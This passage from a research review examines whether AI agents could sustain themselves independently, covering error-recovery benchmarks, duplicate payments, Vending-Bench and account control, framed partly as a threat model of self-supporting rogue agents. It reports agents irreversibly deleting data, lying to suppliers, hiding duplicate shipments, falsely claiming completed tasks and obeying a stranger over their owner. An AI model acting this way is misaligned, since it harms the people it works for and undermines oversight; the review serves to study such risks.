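| Recovery rate $r$ | Approximate hazard per step | Survival at 100 steps | Survival at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 11% | almost 0 |
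| 0.05 | 1.5% | 31% | almost 0 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 44% | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 64% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.15% | 87% | 23% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in the three-state model depends mainly on the recovery rate. That is true when recovery is poor, but even the best possible recovery rate doesn't ensure survival. In the last row, the recovery rate is 0.95, the highest possible when $b$ is 0.05, and the agent still has less than a one-in-four chance of surviving 1,000 steps because one error in 20 turns fatal before it can respond. To last much longer, the agent would have to make fewer errors or make its errors less often fatal, for example by keeping its money in several accounts.

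Some mistakes are also irreversible from the start. An agent that sends its whole balance to the wrong address has no contaminated period in which to notice. If such mistakes happen with probability $d$ per step, the hazard is roughly

$$\lambda \approx d + q \cdot \frac{b}{r+b}$$

and no amount of skill at repair can bring it below $d$.

The three-state model also leaves out that errors tend to cause more errors. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who gave language models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier work. The models' later accuracy fell. A contaminated agent may therefore become less able to recover the longer it stays contaminated, which would make the hazard rise during a run. Experiments are needed to measure $r$ for current agents.

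### Surviving without a finish line

Most tests of agents have an end. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, describe an agent's run as a series of moves between states that ends in either success or fatal failure. The agent only has to succeed before it fails fatally. A quick agent can succeed despite a fairly high hazard because it isn't exposed for long.

A system that has to keep itself running never finishes its task, so if it has a constant chance $\lambda$ of failing at each step, it will eventually fail. On average, it lasts $1/\lambda$ steps. An agent that takes one action a minute takes 43,200 actions in 30 days. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a chance of failure below about one in 62,000 per action.

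A falling hazard helps, but the agent has a chance of never failing only if the hazard falls fast enough that its values at all future steps add up to a finite number. If the hazard were 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the agent would have a 50% chance of never failing. Under a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$, the hazard falls too slowly for this, so the agent will eventually fail.

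An AI system might need to last only a few months to do serious harm, and a population of copies can persist even though each copy eventually fails.

Open-ended survival is also easier than a finite task in one respect, because the standard is lower. METR's tasks require a correct result, so an agent that finishes with an unrepaired error usually fails. A business can deliver bad work, lose the client and carry on. In the three-state model, a contaminated agent still counts as alive. The hazard to survival is therefore lower than the failure rate on tests, perhaps much lower, since most failed tasks would not have led to a closed account or an empty wallet.

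### A time horizon is not a lifespan

The hours in METR's time horizons measure how long a task would take a human. People often take a 16-hour horizon to mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours, a reading METR explicitly rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the human working time that METR uses to describe an agent's ability.

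METR measures time horizons on tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. By its definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the upkeep of a self-supporting system is similarly repetitive. Paying 200 bills is a five-minute task done 200 times, so even an agent with a short time horizon may be able to do it. But the agent has to get nearly all of them right, and if it is 99% reliable on each bill, it has only a 13% chance of paying all 200 correctly.

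For this kind of work, a 99% or 99.9% horizon would be much more informative than a 50% horizon, but METR can't yet measure one. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its entire suite contains. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

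Time horizons also vary by type of task. In January 2026 METR reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon in programming would have a horizon of one to three minutes for clicking through websites, which is how people open most accounts and handle many bills.

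## How often do agents notice and repair their own errors?

In the three-state model, an agent's survival depended heavily on how often it repaired its errors, but Wang and colleagues chose the model's values for illustration. Studies of real runs suggest that recovery depends largely on whether something in the agent's environment shows that its work is wrong.

### After the first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 trajectories, which are full records of agents' steps and their results. The agent was resolving a reported problem in a software project in 565 of these runs, carrying out a task by typing commands into a terminal in 1,851, and analysing biological data in 102. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps. The team built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from these records.

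Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path to a solution. A run counted as a recovery if the agent still solved the task.

Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that had an identifiable first mistake. In 38.5%, they never noticed the mistake, according to a language model that read their reasoning. An error message had usually alerted them when they did notice. They caught the mistake in only about one in seven runs where nothing was visibly broken. More than four in five failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct.

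The overall recovery rate hides a large difference between the two main kinds of work.

| | Software projects | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never noticed its first mistake | 76% | less than half |
| Agent solved the task anyway | 72% | 19% |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software projects usually come with tests. If an agent edits the wrong function, the tests still fail, so the agent tries something else and may find a working fix without ever recognising that the first edit was a mistake. In a terminal, a failed command produces an error message, which probably explains why agents there often notice that something is wrong. But a series of commands can all run properly and still produce the wrong result, and then the agent gets no feedback on whether a repair has worked.

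Noticing a mistake made almost no difference by itself to whether an agent recovered. Within each kind of work, the recovery rates of agents that noticed and agents that didn't were within two percentage points of each other. Noticing appears harmful when all the runs are pooled, because agents notice mistakes most often in terminal tasks, where they seldom recover.

The feedback explanation is plausible, but nobody has checked it by removing the tests from software agents or giving similar tests to terminal agents. Mistakes in the terminal tasks may instead have been harder to fix. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery "directional" because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study. The findings also exclude the 43% of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no single first mistake. The software and terminal runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and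 Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may recover more often.

### Working through a screen

In what Rahman and colleagues call "computer use" tasks, agents typed commands in a terminal rather than clicking through websites. The closest test of clicking through websites is *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents on long tasks across several desktop applications.

Hu and colleagues traced 619 failed runs back to the step where each went wrong. They then put each agent back into its own failed runs, at points from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake. The agent had the record of its earlier work but no warning that anything was wrong. It had three tries and could take up to 100 more steps.

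GPT 5.5 did best, but even at its best starting point it completed only 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three tries. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised mistakes more often than any other agent, up to 44% of the time, but it never completed more than 7.7% of the tasks. Across all six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the problem and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often pointed out an error but left the faulty data in place or corrected only some of the error's consequences.

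These errors are hard to catch partly because they stay hidden for a long time. Among errors that became apparent, the median delay was 17 steps, and 60% first showed at the last step. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual order from a salad chain. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became apparent at step 43, when Kimi-K3 reported that it had finished. By then the agent could no longer see the screenshot from step 3, because the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots.

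These recovery rates understate how well agents repair errors in general. Hu and colleagues started from failed runs and looked for the first harmful action that the agent had not undone, so the test excluded mistakes that agents promptly fixed. It therefore shows what happens to errors that agents miss at first, which are the ones most likely to end a long run. From a clean start, GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the shorter tasks that the team combined into the long ones, again counting the best of three tries.

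*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes a habit that makes such errors more likely. Agents that work through a screen often trust what the interface displays and declare success without checking that the program saved the change or exported the file. An experiment in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) suggests that returning to a sound state is a separate difficulty. Agents succeeded more often when the experimenters returned them to a suitable earlier state than after a simple reset, but on their own they seldom tried to go back and were poor at it. Because the experimenters intervened directly, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of successful and failed runs.

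Agents that depend on error messages have difficulty with websites, which can accept mistakes without showing an error. If a sign-up form accepts a mistyped email address, the agent sees a page confirming the new account but never receives the emailed bills. A careful agent can check its work by reloading the page, looking for the confirmation email, or comparing the balance before and after a payment. But it has to remember to check when nothing looks wrong, or write a program that checks every time.

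### Evidence that agents leave unused

Agents also miss errors when evidence of them is available. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, which were mostly answering research questions. In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence of the error appeared in the trajectory before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

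An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but not the false belief behind it, so the agent returned to the same loop.

Every repair fell short, but the study included only failed runs, so it left out any run in which a team of agents corrected its error and succeeded. The 72% figure is more informative because it means that most of these failures could have been avoided without new information. However, contrary evidence is easier to spot for a reader who already knows that the run failed, and the researchers had not yet systematically checked Claude's annotations by hand.

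### Do errors cause more errors?

In the trajectories that Rahman and colleagues studied, errors tended to follow one another. In software projects, agents got the next step wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a correct one, or about 14 times as often. In terminal tasks, the figures were 58% and 5%, or about 11 times as often.

However, the same pattern can appear when errors have no effect on each other. Suppose that 90% of runs are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. In the pooled records, the next step would be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 43% of the time after a wrong one. This twelvefold difference arises only because a wrong step is a sign that the run is hard. The true cause is probably a mixture of difficult tasks and errors that spread, but these figures can't show how much each contributes.

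To separate the two, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, kept the task the same and changed only the record of earlier work. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

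The more errors the researchers put into the record, the less accurate the model became. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse as the number of errors increased. This is causal evidence that a model's past mistakes can lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

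Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Agents now usually run on reasoning models, so the effect may be much weaker in current systems than in many of the models Sinha and colleagues tested.

But these reasoning models were not repairing earlier errors. The test counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. A model could therefore make no new errors and still end with the wrong total. To recover, an agent also has to suspect the old total and check it.

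*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also reports that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. This result lacks a comparable control for the effect of earlier errors, and the models were old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

### Longer tasks and more chances to fail

Agents do worse on longer tasks, though how much worse varies widely with the kind of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks. The shortest tasks took people up to five minutes, and the longest took at least two hours. The study measured full success and the share of each task completed, over 23,392 runs with two scaffolds. With the basic scaffold, full success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

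| Kind of work | Share completed, shortest tasks | Share completed, longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 90% | 44% |
| Web research | 80% | 63% |
| Processing documents | 74% | 71% |

Performance on document tasks barely declined. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight actions, whereas a software task of the same length takes 15 to 25. With so few actions, the agent has few opportunities to make a mistake. Maintaining a self-supporting system may involve a lot of this kind of work.

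Khanal and colleagues argue that one error makes others more likely, because some models' success rates fell faster as tasks got longer than they would have if errors were independent. That argument is weak, since the average success rate was almost the same in the two groups with the longest tasks, at 50.5% and 52.1%. The study also provides little evidence about recovery from loops. To save money, the researchers stopped any run in which an agent made the same call three times within six steps, so they couldn't observe whether it would have escaped the loop on the fourth attempt.

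The three best models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still completed about 80% of the longest tasks. Khanal and colleagues tested no proprietary models, which they expected to be more reliable.

### Clear errors and forgotten details

Newer agents have done much better in a setting where errors were obvious. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 AI systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, into a shared survival game for seven hours. Each controlled a character that needed food and rest and could make tools, build a house and fight. All 14 used the same general-purpose coding scaffold and, at regular intervals, received a short prompt to continue.

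Most of the agents eventually recovered from errors that the game made explicit. Every agent whose character began to starve found food and ate it. Every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground later found a valid site. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight went on to make something or win a later fight.

The game was forgiving, though, because agents could retry a rejected command with little penalty, and a character that was knocked down could return to the fight. One agent, running on MiMo v2.6 Pro, had 468 building sites rejected in the course of issuing seven successful commands. An online service might well block a customer who submitted 468 invalid forms. Lin and colleagues counted an agent as having recovered however long it took, which is a much easier standard to meet than solving a task within a fixed number of steps.

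The same agents often overlooked things when no error message prompted them. Five of them built a complete house from 37 parts. The guide's page on building also explained how to fit a lock to the door, which took two pieces of wood and one stone. Three of the five fitted the lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities as soon as the counter reached 37 out of 37. Twelve of the 14 agents also filled at most two of their character's five equipment slots and entered dungeons without full armour.

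Lin and colleagues ran the seven-hour game only once, so luck may have decided which agents remembered the lock. Still, the broad difference between explicit errors and forgotten details fits what Hu and colleagues found in desktop work. For an agent running a business, a declined card would resemble the rejected building site, because the agent learns of the problem at once. A backup that nobody has tried to restore would be more like the missing lock, because the omission does no harm until the agent needs the backup.

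### Mistakes that no repair can undo

Some errors cannot be undone once made. Rahman and colleagues also searched their trajectories for unsafe actions and found 65, mostly overwritten files and deleted data or databases. None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The benchmark scored one run as a success even though the agent, after running out of disk space, had cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

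The trajectories contain about 75,000 steps, so agents took an irreversible unsafe action roughly once every 1,500 steps, or about once a day at one action a minute. This is a very rough guide to how often an agent running alone would do serious damage, because the count varied with the language model that judged the actions, the runs mostly used models from 2025, and many deletions would not stop an agent from operating.

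### Can checkers, notes or training close the gap?

A second system that checks the agent's work could supply some of the missing feedback. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence would have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, but they did not rerun the agents with a checker. Rahman and colleagues found that the best of six leading models located the first mistake in only 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs.

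Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes. They gave it several finished attempts at each task and had it choose the one most likely to be correct. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks. The terminal set had only 89 tasks, so its gain amounts to seven or eight more tasks solved.

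This method requires attempting a task several times and throwing away the failures. That works for code, but an agent can't send a customer five emails and then pick the best. When work has immediate consequences, a checker would have to catch a mistake before the agent acted on it. Rahman and colleagues propose using Scout this way, but the gains they report come from choosing among finished attempts.

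Going back to a saved state has similar limits. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the restored agents would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also doesn't reverse what it has done in the outside world, and the restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

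Simple changes to an agent's memory have not helped much either. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad that the scaffold showed them at every turn. On long tasks, the notepad worsened the performance of six of the ten models and made no clear difference to the other four. Writing notes used up steps, and the growing notes took up space in the text the model had to read.

Shortening an agent's history can also hurt its performance. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports that success on the same tasks fell faster when agents saw a shortened history than when they saw the full one. But Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns protected models that did not reason from the influence of their own errors. These results are compatible if shortening the history removes both old mistakes and facts that the agent still needs. A good scaffold would have to distinguish the two, which is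 much of what noticing an error involves.

Training on examples of recovery looks more promising. Hu and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 runs in which an agent made a real mistake, continued for a while, and then corrected it. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a similar amount of text from successful runs. When they put the models into runs that had gone wrong, the original recognised the problem 19.9% of the time, the model trained on successes 23.6%, and the model trained on recoveries 35.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice at recovery rather than from more practice at the tasks.

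Recovery training also raised the model's success on ordinary tasks from 9.2% to 24.5%, counting the best of three tries. But when the trained model took over a run 20 or more steps after the original model's mistake, it never finished a task, though it completed more of the work than before.

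## Can agents look after accounts and money for weeks?

To support itself, an agent would have to open accounts, keep control of them, pay each bill exactly once, keep accurate records, and earn more than it spends. The best agents can now run a simulated shop for a year at a healthy profit. They have done much worse in the real world, partly because of their own mistakes and partly because online services are designed for human customers.

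### Opening an account

The agents in the 2023 pilot had trouble opening accounts, partly because they were careless and partly because of checks meant to keep software out. In more recent projects, people have done much of this work. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks in the spring of 2026. The agents had to earn their own running costs, but people created their accounts. Masumori and colleagues blame sign-up barriers, phone verification, CAPTCHAs and unstable logins, and argue that an agent can't yet obtain an identity on its own. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues encouraged six other agents to set up their own email accounts in February 2026, which took a lot of human help. Neither project was designed to measure how much of the trouble a more careful agent would have avoided.

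Better models will make fewer mistakes on forms, but whether they get accounts will also depend on what services require. Services may relax their rules if agents become valuable customers, or tighten them if fraud increases.

Identity checks also come mostly at the start, so an agent using an account that a person set up may not face one for a long time. The checks therefore affect whether an operation starts more than how long it lasts. But a service can repeat a check, for example after an unusual login, and an agent with no person to help it pass could then lose an account it had managed well.

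### Keeping control of an account

An agent can also damage an account it already controls. In the simulated software company that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent renamed its own chat account and then waited 81 turns for a reply. It was able to change the name because it had logged in as an administrator. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two, renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague, changed anything outside the agent. Evidence of the mistake appeared twice in what the agent read.

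In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent named Ash asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so when the researcher kept pressing, it reset its email setup and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Ash asked for confirmation before taking this drastic step, but it asked the researcher rather than its owner.

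An OpenLife agent called liv made a different mistake when it ran a command with an API key (a password for software) from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent the email. This did no serious damage, and the agents then began recording how much they trusted each contact.

These cases show that an agent can lose an account by doing what a stranger asks, even when the task poses no technical difficulty. They don't show how often an agent working quietly by itself would lose one, because they are individual cases and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents in *Agents of Chaos* fail.

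### Paying once and only once

Shapira and colleagues also told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop, and getting the instruction right took several days. The same mistake with payments could be expensive.

An agent can easily repeat a payment by accident. If the connection times out before the agent gets a reply, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply got lost. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, or leave the bill unpaid if it gives up.

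*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests how agents handle this uncertainty. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and support tickets, and disrupts selected requests in twelve ways. It keeps a hidden record of everything the services did. Li ran 25,930 trials with nine models, normally instructing the agent to do everything exactly once.

In the textbook case, where a request went through but the reply got lost, the six strongest models repeated the request only 0.5% of the time, because they checked what had happened before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it 18% of the time.

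Checking did not prevent duplicates when the first request was still on its way. The agent looked, found nothing, and sent a second request, and then both went through. The strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of these trials. They also produced duplicates in 74% of trials where the network delivered a single request twice and the agent saw no error.

Li proves that no amount of care can solve the delayed-request problem by checking alone. Imagine two situations. In one, the first payment has failed for good, and in the other it is still in progress. Until it goes through, every check gives the same result in both. An agent that always gets the bill paid must eventually send a second payment in the first situation. Since it can't tell the situations apart, it will do the same in the second and pay twice. More precisely, suppose the agent always finishes within time $T$ of the timeout,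 and the service's records lag by $\lambda$. The agent will then pay twice whenever the delay $\delta$ of the first payment satisfies

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the maximum delay. Li tried delays from 40 seconds to two hours. Software that made the agent wait an hour before checking raised the success rate to 84%, but each trial took 50 simulated minutes on average.

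A much better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out the request with that label at most once, so the agent can safely resend it. In LIMBO's standard version, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. Li then made every service accept them and compared the results for four models.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates with the standard services | Duplicates when every service accepts keys |
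|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| It went through, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in progress and went through later | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98% of the disrupted trials. The remaining duplicates came from clerical errors in which an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second. Software that attached the keys automatically raised the rate of exactly-once success to 99%.

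Paying a bill twice is therefore mostly a problem with the service and the scaffold, and ordinary engineering can fix much of it. The billing service in LIMBO follows the rules of Stripe, a payment company, so this protection already exists for some real payments. An agent that pays by clicking through a website can't attach a key itself and has to rely on the site to catch a repeat payment.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report results in *UndoBench* that look much worse. They ran each of 12 business tasks twice, once normally and once with a lost reply. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of the normal runs. With a scaffold that simply retried failed calls, they recovered from the lost reply in only 21% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded.

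This low figure probably reflects the retry rule more than the models' judgment. The same rule worked 78% of the time when the fault came before the service had changed anything, because repeating the request then did no harm. When every service accepted keys, recovery from a lost reply rose to 97%. Li also found that automatic retries cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%.

Requests that stopped halfway were harder. On four such tasks, neither simple retries nor keys on individual calls ever worked, and checking before retrying worked on only one. On another, a leftover lock file blocked further work, and the agent's software had no permitted way to clean up.

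Both benchmarks cause faults deliberately, so their duplicate rates are not rates per payment. LIMBO agents produced no duplicates when nothing went wrong. If we assume that one payment in 1,000 is delayed, an agent that pays twice in 56% of those cases would have about an 11% chance of making at least one double payment over 200 bills. A supplier may refund a double payment, so the mistake will usually cost money without ending the business.

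An agent with no owner would be worse off in one respect, because it would have nobody to ask whether a request went through. LIMBO includes a human operator who can find out. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models asked this operator in 87% of the trials where a request had gone through without a clear reply. Asking was the safer policy. Their duplicate rate was 13%, compared with around 30% when they could check for themselves and trusted an incomplete answer.

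Duplicates also lead to false records. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. An agent that fails to detect a duplicate payment won't request a refund, and its accounts will show more money than it has.

### Keeping a shop's books for a simulated year

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, built Vending-Bench to see whether a model could run a simple vending machine business for a long time. The work involves thousands of decisions, each of them easy. Wang and colleagues note that in the original version, every model had some runs that failed because it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. According to the AI podcast Latent Space, Claude tried to call the FBI over the vending machine's $2 daily charge.

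Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder than the original in some ways. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. But the agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders than in the original.

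A model's Vending-Bench score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over several runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September and the cost of running some of the models. The highest score so far appears in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November.

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model for the year |
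|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | not reported |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | not reported |

Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money, while Grok 4.7, three versions later, made about $10,000. GPT-6 Sol's profit was more than 130 times what the model cost to run. If a real business were as profitable, an agent could make many expensive mistakes and still cover its costs.

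Andon Labs reports that the best models also used their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of getting worse, and were good at finding low prices. Forgetting orders no longer seems to separate the leading models.

Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest public models, but it came twelfth. According to 新智元, it recognised that it was being tested and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained poorly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Its memory was also a weakness. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to the model's unwillingness to take risks. An agent can evidently do badly at business for reasons that have little to do with bookkeeping.

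A simulated year is also a much shorter test than it sounds, because a run takes only 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per simulated day. At one message a minute, a run would last two to four days. The agent gets a machine, a location, a bank account and a steady stream of customers, and never has to decide what kind of business to start. You also can't tell much about the worst runs from an average balance. If a self-supporting agent goes bankrupt in one run out of six, the profits from the other five can't rescue that copy unless the copies share their money.

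The simulation also penalises bad conduct less than a real market might. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers could close an account over behaviour like this, and real customers could dispute the charge, so some of the profit may come from conduct that would make a real business fail sooner. GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests and still made more money than any of the three, so a high score doesn't require deception.

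Competition also reduces profits. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut each other. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 on its own to $10,530 in games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. That is still a lot of money for an agent that costs so little to run, but it was competing with only two other models that had the same starting position, rather than with established companies.

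### A shop with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea in the real world with Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic saw it as a first test of whether AI could manage and acquire economic resources. In the first phase, the agent could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but it did not make a profit. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes this to accumulated mistakes and to discounts that customers could exploit.

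The shop did better in the second phase, after Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles for additional agents. IntuitionLabs points out that nobody can say how much each change helped, because the companies made them all together. The improvement could have come from a more reliable model or from better procedures around it.

New procedures did not stop customers from talking the agents into giving things away. At The Wall Street Journal, somebody showed the shopkeeping agent a forged company document and fake board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had stopped all sales for profit and suspended the powers of a second agent, which acted as chief executive. The shopkeeping agent passed this on to the chief executive, which accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

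A business on the open internet attracts professional fraudsters, even if most shops don't have customers who forge board minutes, as the staff did for fun. The simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 can be dishonest too, so leading models have some ability to cope with bad offers. Project Vend adds customers who can keep trying new stories until one works. Checking whether a claim is true before giving up money is an everyday skill, like reading an invoice, and an agent that lacks it may lose its savings even if it keeps good books.

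### Finding something to sell

The OpenLife agents had the hardest task, because nobody gave them a business. They ran on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and could write, program, post online and look for paying work. They started with a fixed balance of $600 and were meant to stop operating when it ran out. None earned enough in time to keep going. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

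The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that the agent sami had compiled. That would cover eight hours at $15 a day. The agents produced plenty of work, but almost nobody paid for it. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and sami wrote a blog and built a game.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons. The agents' mechanisms for sustained, self-directed work were inadequate, and agents have very few ways to earn money online. Services blocked some of their attempts, and login failures made earning harder as their budgets shrank. The researchers also observed that a model could competently solve a problem it was given but was much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. This weakness is at least as much a failure of initiative or strategy as of everyday reliability.

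A simple clerical fault wasted some of the money. Early on, the scaffold woke the agent every five minutes, even at night. Each waking cost a few cents, so the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The agent noticed the problem, but it was the researchers who lengthened the interval. They later let the agents set it for themselves.

OpenLife is weak evidence about the most such agents could earn. Until late April, the agents' standing instructions told them not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and to stay silent when nobody addressed them. They had only about two weeks under more favourable instructions before the allowance began. The researchers also kept changing the system while it ran. Newer models might do better, and a project aimed at profit might have given the agents more promising work than essays and music.

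But people helped throughout the twelve weeks by creating accounts, repairing failures and making changes that the agents requested, so the results don't show that the agents could have kept themselves running, even with unlimited money. A comparison with Vending-Bench suggests that running a business somebody else has set up is much easier for an agent than finding customers.

### Agents that use their owners' accounts

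Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse avoid most of this difficulty for ordinary work, such as ordering groceries or answering email. Users connect the agents to existing accounts, supply the means of payment and accept responsibility for what happens, so the agents don't need to prove who they are or earn their own money.

The owner also makes up for some of the agent's unreliability. A person may notice a strange charge on a bank statement, get back into a locked account, or answer when the agent is unsure whether a payment went through. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied relied heavily on this kind of help from their owners. Even when told to act independently, they usually asked for detailed instructions and rarely scheduled tasks for themselves. Those agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, so current consumer agents may need less supervision.

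Little of this applies to an agent with no owner. Millions of other agents may use a person's legal identity with permission, but that doesn't give this agent one to use, and the person who connected an account can disconnect it. Success with personal agents would show that a model can handle accounts competently, but not that it could obtain or keep them on its own.

The gap is smaller for the self-sovereign agents Qu and colleagues describe, which someone launches and then neglects. Such an agent could start with its owner's working accounts and valid card, and would need nothing new until the card expired or a service required the owner's involvement again. It might run for months with modest clerical skills if it earned enough or the owner never checked the bill.

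Wide use of personal agents could also change the barriers. Shops that want business from these agents have a reason to accept orders from software, and automated account activity will look less suspicious when many customers use agents. Services could respond by asking more often which person an agent acts for, which would favor agents with an attentive owner and hinder those without one.

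## Has reliability improved as fast as capability?

Leading models now rarely forget their orders when running a simulated shop, but they have also become much better at programming and hacking. Everyday reliability can be the limiting skill only if it arrives after those skills, so it matters which is improving faster. Researchers seem to disagree about this. A Princeton University team found that agents' reliability rose only slightly over two years of rapid progress, while METR finds that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are getting longer about as fast as the tasks they complete 50% of the time.

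### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

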